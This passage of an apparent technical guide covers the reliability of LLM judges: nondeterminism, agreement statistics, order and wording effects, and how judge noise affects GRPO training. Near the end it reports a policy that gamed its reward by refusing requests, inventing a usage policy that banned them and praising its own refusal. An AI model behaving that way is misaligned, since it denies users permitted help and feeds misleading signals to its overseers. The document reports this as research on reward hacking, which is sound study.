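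Tamba then made 690 calls to judges from two providers, under seven conditions. Setting the temperature to zero reduced changed verdicts but did not eliminate them. One or two of the seven borderline items got inconsistent verdicts even when a further setting restricted the judge to its single most likely token. Because these items were borderline, the result doesn't show how often verdicts on ordinary items would change.

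Without random sampling, the variation has to come from the logits. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

The calculations that produce a model's next token normally add numbers in a fixed order if the input is the same, and a GPU can repeat one matrix multiplication 1,000 times with identical results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, therefore argues that the variation is not mainly caused by GPU cores finishing, and so adding numbers, in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought.

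The same prompt can produce slightly different logits on a quiet server and a busy one. A server processes requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum by itself, but with a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and add up the partial results. This changes the order of addition, which can slightly change the result.

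The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The judge then continues from different text and may reach a different verdict. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrated this divergence with one prompt to Qwen3-8B at temperature zero. When the server processed eight copies of the prompt together, the output differed from the single-copy output from the 58th token onwards. Batches of 32 and 128 happened to match the single-copy output. A training team that runs its own judge has the same problem, since the number of rollouts awaiting a grade affects the batch size.

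Thinking Machines Lab's solution makes the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this produced 1,000 identical outputs from Qwen3-8B but added about 61.5% overhead, which another team's later version cut to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this overhead is why developers mostly use such methods for debugging and not for serving models to users. Fixing the random seed adds less overhead, but it controls only the sampling, not these numerical differences.

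#### Changes by the provider

A judge's scores can also shift because the provider has changed its systems. Scale AI, a company that builds and evaluates AI agents for businesses, reports that the results of identical evaluations moved by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. It saw this with judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic while testing a chatbot for students. Scale AI attributes the variation to frequent changes to the providers' systems and to batching in models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, or experts. It argues that other requests in the batch can affect which experts handle a given request.

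This account comes from Scale AI, which promotes its own solution to the problem and did not isolate either cause. If the chatbot wrote new answers for each test, some of the shift would also have come from the chatbot. Scale AI's solution combines three judges with differently worded prompts, and the company says this cut the variance by at least half. The claim is plausible, because averaging three independent judges would cut the variance by two thirds.

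A team can avoid unannounced upgrades by requesting a fixed version of a model, but only while the provider offers it. Ayyagari (2026) planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, but Google's cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. Providers can also remove settings. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting, so a team cannot set it to zero.

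### Measuring a judge's agreement with itself

The disagreement rate between two gradings, used earlier to audit a grader, has a weakness. A judge that passes nearly everything will rarely disagree with itself, even if its few fails are random. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two verdicts on the same response, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two verdicts drawn at random across all responses. Perfect agreement gives α = 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

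For pass-or-fail verdicts, *D*ₒ is the disagreement rate and *D*ₑ is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall pass rate. In the earlier audit example, 3% of paired gradings disagreed and 40% of rollouts passed, so α = 1 − 0.03/0.48 = 0.94. This α is also the share of reward variance that comes from differences between outputs. If 98% of rollouts had passed, the same 3% disagreement rate would give an α of 0.23.

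The disagreement between two numerical scores is usually measured as their squared difference. The table shows two sets of four responses, with each response scored twice from 1 to 10.

| | First response | Second | Third | Fourth | *D*ₒ | *D*ₑ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality | 9, 9 | 7, 5 | 4, 4 | 2, 4 | 2 | 11.5 | 0.83 |
| Mostly good | 10, 10 | 9, 7 | 7, 7 | 6, 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |

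In both sets, two scores stay the same and two move by two points. The judge is equally noisy, but alpha is much lower for the second set because the responses are closer in quality. (Some software applies a small-sample correction, which would give 0.85 and 0.56.)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is based on the same comparison. In its simplest form, it is the variance between responses divided by the total variance, including the noise from repeated scoring, so it also depends on which responses are chosen. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an extreme example with a related statistic, which measures how well the parts of a grading rubric agree. The statistic was 0.52, but a scorer that made no errors would have produced the same value on those responses.

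A judge that reliably separates good essays from bad ones may still be unable to rank eight similar attempts at the same task. A team should therefore calculate alpha or the ICC on responses like those its policy produces, and also report the raw disagreement rate or the standard deviation of repeated scores.

### What repeated tests have found

Three studies measured self-agreement. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three openly available models three times each at a temperature of 0.6. The models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with news articles, rated summaries on four qualities, and compared pairs of chatbot conversations from the MT-Bench benchmark.

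In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to choose between two good answers to each of 29 questions. Each model made every choice 50 times at temperature 1.0 and 10 times at temperature zero. Ayyagari tested four judges at temperature zero on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts. Each judge compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer and repeated every comparison ten times, for 5,000 comparisons in all.

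| Study | Judge | Task | Temperature | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Llama 3.1 70B | Consistency of summaries | 0.6 | α = 0.33 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Consistency of summaries | 0.6 | α = 0.63 |
| | Qwen3-32B | Consistency of summaries | 0.6 | α = 0.79 |
| | Qwen3-32B | Comparing conversations | 0.6 | α = 0.56 |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | Choosing between good answers | 1.0 | 13.3% minority verdicts |
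| | GPT-4o-mini | Choosing between good answers | 0 | 2.8% minority verdicts |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | Choosing between good answers | 1.0 | 13.9% minority verdicts |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | Choosing between good answers | 0 | 7.9% minority verdicts |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Arena-Hard | 0 | 4.9% disagreement |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Arena-Hard | 0 | 5.2% disagreement |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Arena-Hard | 0 | 3.6% disagreement |
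| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Arena-Hard | 0 | 0.13% disagreement |

Yagubyan uses "flip rate" to mean the flake rate, while Ayyagari uses it to mean the disagreement rate. If only two verdicts are possible, a flake rate of 10% means a disagreement rate of 18%.

An alpha of 0.33 is very low. If half the summaries were marked inconsistent, two gradings would differ on about a third of all the summaries. With Haldar and Hockenmaier's best judge, Qwen3-32B, they would differ on about 11%. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversation comparisons.

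In Ayyagari's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict about 40 times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same platform. The measured rates may be too low, because the platform may have returned some stored verdicts instead of running the judge again. It can't have done so for every repeated run, because even Haiku's verdicts sometimes changed. The results also don't show whether the differences came from the models or from how the platform ran them.

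Most of the noise disappeared when Ayyagari averaged over the whole benchmark. Reruns never changed which of the ten models beat the reference overall, regardless of the judge. This is reassuring for a benchmark with hundreds of prompts but less so for training, where each score affects the update separately.

### Which responses get unstable scores

Noise in a judge's scores changes the pass/fail verdict most often when a response's average score is near the threshold. Suppose a judge's score for the same response varies between gradings with a standard deviation of 3 points out of 100, and a response passes if it scores above 60. A response that averages 75 almost always passes. One that averages 62 passes 75% of the time, so two gradings of it disagree 38% of the time.

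If the judge in the same example reports whole-number scores instead of pass or fail, two gradings of a response will match only about 9% of the time, but most differences will be a few points. A pass-or-fail verdict hides these differences for most responses but turns them into the largest possible difference for borderline ones.

The measurements fit this picture. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, 87.5% of comparisons got the same verdict in all ten runs. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, and half of these unstable comparisons split 7 to 3 or more evenly. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini had a median flake rate of 4%, but eight of the 29 questions had rates above 20%, which raised the mean to 13.3%. One question reached 56% with GPT-4.1-mini, which was possible only because the judge could also declare a tie.

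A judge may change its choice between two answers because they are equally good. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some safety judges changed their preferences at temperature zero, and attributed this to nearly equal logits for the two options. Yagubyan's judges had to pick the better of two answers, but they also scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 10. The average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.6 across repeated scores for the same answer.

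#### How many gradings settle a close call

Repeating the judgment helps much less on close calls. Yagubyan calculated how many trials a majority vote needs to match the majority of all 50. On average, three trials matched it 90% of the time and 11 matched it 95% of the time. For the 15 questions with flake rates of at least 10%, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. (The paper's abstract implies that 15 trials are enough for 95% on these questions, which its detailed results contradict.)

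This requirement comes from the questions on which the judge's verdicts are most evenly split. If a judge prefers one answer 55% of the time, a majority of 15 trials will pick that answer only 65% of the time. These calculations also measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong.

#### Missing information and vague criteria

Judges also vary more when the prompt omits context. Ayyagari had judges score the second half of two-part conversations without showing them the first half, so they might see a revised answer but not the original. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the order of two models' scores changed between runs 7.5% of the time on second halves and 5.4% on first halves. The order also changed more often on second halves with the other three judges.

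There is less direct evidence about vague criteria. All three of Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges had low self-agreement when rating the fluency of summaries, and two of them were much more consistent when rating coherence and factual accuracy. Fluency may be harder to define, but alpha would also be low if most of the summaries were fluent, for the reason shown in the worked example. *iRULER* (2026) reports high self-agreement for a judge that scored essays against a detailed rubric. Over five runs per essay, alpha was at least 0.82 for every criterion and 0.95 for the total score, which had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points out of 100. These results suggest that specific criteria help, but they come from different judges and tasks.

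Small changes in a judge's scores can still matter if the responses are similar. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) scored eight successive attempts at transcribing each of 39 tables, in three rounds. All three scores were identical for 68.6% of the attempts. For the rest, the scores sometimes differed by 10 points or more, and in one case by 25. The judge gave the top score to the same attempts in all three rounds for only 16 of the 39 tables.

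Temperature strongly affects the size of these changes. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The five-score averages ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures, but the responses came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy, so they were easier to rank than similar attempts at one task.

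### Sensitivity to wording and order

A judge may also change its verdict when someone rewords the prompt or swaps the order of two answers. This is different from run-to-run variance, because the input has changed. To separate the two, a team has to run the judge several times on each version of the prompt and compare the averages.

Suppose a judge prefers a certain answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. If the order is random, the judge prefers that answer 60% of the time, and the variance of its verdict is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With a fixed order, the variance would be 0.16 in one order and 0.24 in the other, or 0.20 on average. The random order therefore adds 0.04. Always putting this answer first would remove the variance due to order, but would consistently bias the verdict in the answer's favour.

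Yagubyan's experiment randomised the order of the answers between trials, so some of the flips at temperature zero may be due to order rather than numerical differences. The paper also uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the one written by GPT-4o-mini. Its finding that GPT-4o-mini chose A on 21 of 29 questions could reflect a preference for the first position or for the model's own writing.

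Ayyagari kept the order of the two responses fixed during each set of repetitions and then swapped it. In a pilot with 80 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a disagreement rate of 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same model won overall in every run. Verdicts therefore varied between repetitions even when the order stayed the same. One of the two models being compared was clearly stronger, so the test might have missed an order effect on closer pairs.

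The wording of a judge's prompt can also affect its verdict. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tested both on ten questions, with 20 trials for each judge and prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, because the majority of 20 trials can vary on a close question.

### When a repeatable judge is wrong

As with a test suite, repeated grading cannot reveal a judge's systematic errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

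*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how misaligned a model's answers were. Over three runs at temperature zero, 94% of the scores were identical and the ICC was 0.977. Haiku agreed less with a second judge (alpha = 0.627). Its run-to-run noise was far too small to explain that disagreement, so the two judges must have applied different standards or made different errors.

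Judges can also disagree consistently about which model is better. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked its own answers to the Arena-Hard prompts above those of Qwen3-235B, whereas all three Claude judges preferred Qwen's. Gemini may favour its own writing, but a length limit had cut off some of the answers, and the judges may have differed in how they scored those.

Making a judge more repeatable does not necessarily make it more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the judges' verdicts on summaries with human labels, then averaged the judges' accuracy on consistent summaries and their accuracy on inconsistent ones.

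| Judge | One sampled verdict | Sampling turned off | Majority of three sampled verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

Turning off sampling didn't make the judges more accurate. The researchers conclude that it made them less accurate, but this is less certain because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the normal variation between runs. Turning off sampling or fixing the random seed can turn a judge's random errors into systematic ones. Fixing Python's hash seed can have the same effect on a test.

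## Training on a judge whose scores vary

GRPO divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, so even tiny random differences between a judge's scores can produce full-sized updates. If eight equally good responses get scores that differ only by chance, the typical advantage after the division is about 1 in magnitude, whether the scores varied by 0.07 points or by a full point. If seven responses score 7.0 and one scores 7.1, the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single pass among seven fails.

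*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as true quality plus random noise. When a group's responses are close in quality, most of the standard deviation of their scores is noise, and dividing by it magnifies that noise. Leaving out the division improved training when the rewards were fine-grained and noisy, but had little effect on mathematics problems with repeatable pass-or-fail rewards.

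### How much of the variance reflects quality

Let σtrue be the standard deviation of true quality within a group, and σjudge the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same response. If the reward is the mean of *k* independent scores, the share of its variance that reflects quality is

σ²true / (σ²true + σ²judge/*k*)

The table uses assumed values of 0.5 points for σtrue and 1 point for σjudge. Its third column shows the average advantage of a response whose true quality is one σtrue above the group's average. This advantage is roughly the square root of the quality share.

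| Scores per response | Share of variance from quality | Average advantage | Chance that the advantage is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.45 | 70% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.71 | 86% |
| 16 | 80% | 0.89 | 98% |

The last column uses a formula from Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*. For normally distributed noise, the chance of the correct sign is

Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/*G*))

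where SNR is σ²true divided by σ²judge/*k*, and *G* is the group size, here eight.

Scoring each of eight responses 16 times takes 128 judge calls per task. The earlier formula for dividing a budget gives a best *k* of 2 in this example if a rollout takes as much compute as one score, and 8 if it takes 16 times as much.

Like alpha, the quality share is lower when responses are similar, so benchmark results can overstate it. In Yagubyan's experiment, 55.3% of the variance in scores came from differences between questions and 44.7% from judge noise. With that much noise, a true difference of 0.36 points between two answers to the same question would account for only about 15% of the average squared difference between their observed scores.

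### Groups with no real differences

If all the responses are equally good, the quality share is zero for any *k*. Averaging 16 scores cuts the noise to a quarter, but dividing by the group's standard deviation scales it back up. Filters that drop groups with identical rewards rarely remove these groups, because noisy averages seldom match exactly.

A team could skip groups whose score differences look like noise. With eight responses and four scores each, an F-test divides the variance of the eight average scores by the variance expected from noise alone. If the team keeps a group only when this ratio exceeds 2.42, it keeps 5% of the groups with no real differences. But in the worked example, where the responses do differ, it would discard about two thirds of the groups.

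A gentler solution is to skip the division by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Averaging 16 scores then does reduce the noise in the update to a quarter. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation has a similar effect, because one group barely changes that value.

A team can also keep dividing by the group's standard deviation but do the averaging afterwards. It scores the whole group several times, calculates advantages separately for each round, and then averages them. If the responses are equally good, each round produces random advantages with a typical size of 1, and averaging four rounds halves that to 0.5.

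### Evidence on averaging and voting

The closest test of averaging in training used answers from different people instead of repeated scores from a judge. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to answer Reddit requests for recommendations, such as films. In their main dataset, an average of about five people had replied to each request. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, rewards the model's list for matching the suggestions of one randomly chosen person. That random choice accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages.

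A model trained with advantages calculated separately for each person and then averaged found 0.93 percentage points more of the suggested titles. The researchers preferred a method that needs less computation, which rewards a title if anyone suggested it. Across ten settings, this method matched Rank-GRPO's 2,000-step validation score in 25% to 53% as many steps. Its lead over Rank-GRPO was often smaller when they trained both methods until neither improved.

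Averaging the rewards before normalising them was riskier. If one of 40 people suggested a title and only one of the model's eight lists includes it, normalising gives that list the same advantage as if all 40 had suggested it. One run with averaged rewards became unstable, but another, which controlled the length of the lists, did as well as the preferred method. People's tastes differ for good reasons, so these gains may not carry over to noise in a judge's scores.

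Most tests of voting over a judge's own samples have measured the judge's accuracy, not the policy it trains. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, combining several verdicts took three times the computation and raised average accuracy by 0.9 points. Letting the judge reason before its verdict took 1.8 times the computation and raised accuracy by 10.5 points.

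Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also found that voting over 5 or 16 samples of a reasoning judge improved accuracy only modestly. They did not use voting in policy training because of the extra compute it requires. Instead, the judge compared each pair of responses once in each order, and the training system dropped the pair if the verdicts conflicted. This removes some close comparisons with only two judge calls per pair.

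### Expected scores from token probabilities

If a judge gives a score without explaining it first, one call can provide the average of all the scores it might have given. The software reads the probability *p*(*x*) of each possible score *x* and calculates the expected score:

*s* = Σ *x* · *p*(*x*)

If the judge gives a 6 with probability 10%, a 7 with probability 60% and an 8 with probability 30%, the expected score is 7.2. A single sampled score would have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the mean of 16 samples would have a standard deviation of 0.15. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used expected scores as rewards to distinguish more finely between responses. Averaging sampled scores approximates the expected score. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe an earlier method, G-Eval, that drew 20 scores from GPT-4 for each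 response.

The calculation helps much less with a reasoning judge, because most of the variation comes from the explanation the judge writes. Removing that variation requires several complete samples.

Expected scores also break ties. If the judge's most likely score for all eight responses is 7, the expected scores might range from 7.01 to 7.04. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these small differences into full-sized advantages, even if the differences reflect only wording.

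To measure how much wording affects a judge's scores, Zheng and colleagues produced 55 versions of each of 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, changing the presentation but not the plan. At temperature zero, Gemini-3-Flash always gave identical text the same score. But for medium- and high-quality plans for eight people, its scores for different versions of the same plan had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points. Averaging repeated calls or using expected scores would not remove this variation.

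### Judge panels

A panel of different judges can average out individual preferences that a single judge would repeat each time it scored. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had language models score 977 essays from ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam, three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences between essays on the same topic contributed about 13,700 to the variance in scores, individual judges' disagreements about particular essays contributed 3,471, and variation between repeated scores contributed 1,877.

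The next table shows the quality share calculated from these figures. Responses in a GRPO group are probably more alike than students' essays, so the last column uses a tenth of the essays' variance in quality.

| Scoring method | Quality share, ENEM essays | Quality share, more similar responses |
|---|---|---|
| One score from one judge | 72% | 20% |
| 16 scores from one judge | 79% | 28% |
| One score from each of four judges | 91% | 51% |

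One score from each of four judges does better than 16 scores from one judge, with a quarter of the calls. However, the calculation counts any error shared by all the judges as quality, so it overstates the benefit of a panel.

Every judge on the panel should score every response in the group, because otherwise differences in strictness between judges become noise. In the ENEM study, the strictest judge averaged 189 points below the human scores and the most lenient averaged 30 points above. A judge's strictness can be very consistent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that when one judge mis-scored essays in a set, its scores were too low 99.5% of the time. If every judge scores the whole group, GRPO cancels a constant difference in strictness when it subtracts the group's mean.

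A panel also changes what the policy learns. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 19 judges and found that Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness. According to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge can pass its own preferences to the policy through its scores. In one setting, tested with eight pairs of training runs, training on only the part of the reward that two judges shared almost eliminated this transfer.

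### Narrower criteria and joint scoring

Splitting a judgment into narrow yes-or-no criteria does not reliably make the reward more stable or more useful. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small models on medical and scientific questions, rewarding each response for how well it met criteria specific to that question. They compared yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10.

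Ratings led to a higher average test score than yes-or-no verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge. They also produced fewer ties in all eight settings and were more repeatable in seven. Many of the differences in test scores were small, though, and ratings were not consistently more accurate.

In the travel-plan study, yes-or-no checklists were more sensitive to wording than a single overall score. When plans were for eight people, the variance between versions was 2.22 with a checklist, 1.57 with an overall score and 0.82 with a rubric that had fixed dimensions and weights.

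Judging all the criteria in one call saves computation, but Zhang and colleagues found that it usually made verdicts less repeatable and left more groups with identical rewards. Policies trained this way did better than those trained with separate calls in only six of 16 comparisons.

A judge can also score all the responses in a group in one call, which should make it apply the same standard to each. But a response's score may then depend on the other responses in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that this dependence changes the objective GRPO optimises, and that dividing by the standard deviation distorts the objective further. In an example with a bonus for diverse answers, the division shifted the expected result of training by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

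Liu and colleagues compared every response in a group with every other and used each response's share of wins as its reward. A group of eight has 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with scoring each response separately.

### Consistent errors in the March 2026 study

Policies can learn to exploit errors that a judge makes every time, and averaging does not remove these errors. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues studied this using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then learned to predict the score through training with GRPO.

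The researchers used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold-standard judge then scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

Every non-reasoning judge led to overoptimization, the problem described earlier for reward models. Most of the policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline. The rewards were expected scores, which already average over every score a non-reasoning judge might give, so more samples from the same judge would not have helped.

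Policies trained with reasoning judges earned steadily higher gold-standard scores, but the Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that banned them and add a note praising its own refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 outputs that the researchers inspected. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's prompt several times but failed to counter the trick.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, which rated this policy's creative writing above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on the Arena-Hard benchmark. A panel of these judges would therefore probably have rewarded the trick too.

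A judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on fixed responses did not predict how well it worked in training. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters reached an alpha of 0.897 when given criteria written by the gold-standard judge, and a reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters reached 0.893. Training with the non-reasoning judge still lowered the policies' scores from the gold-standard judge, while training with the reasoning judge raised them.

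#### Conflicting results on reasoning judges

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they trained policies for creative writing. They used online DPO, which has a judge choose between two of the policy's responses and trains the policy towards the preferred one. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but judges that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The policies' best ratings differed by an average of 126 Elo points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%.

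In each study, the more successful judges worked the same way as the evaluator. The gold-standard judge in the March study reasoned before scoring, whereas the evaluator used by Raychev and colleagues answered directly. Both results may therefore partly reflect similarity to the evaluator rather than better writing. When Raychev and colleagues checked 80 comparisons with a different model, it chose the policy trained with the direct judge 42 times, which is inconclusive.

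Training a judge further can make it more accurate but less useful for training policies. In one experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. A team should therefore compare judges by the policies trained with them, and have both a different evaluator and human readers assess those policies' outputs.
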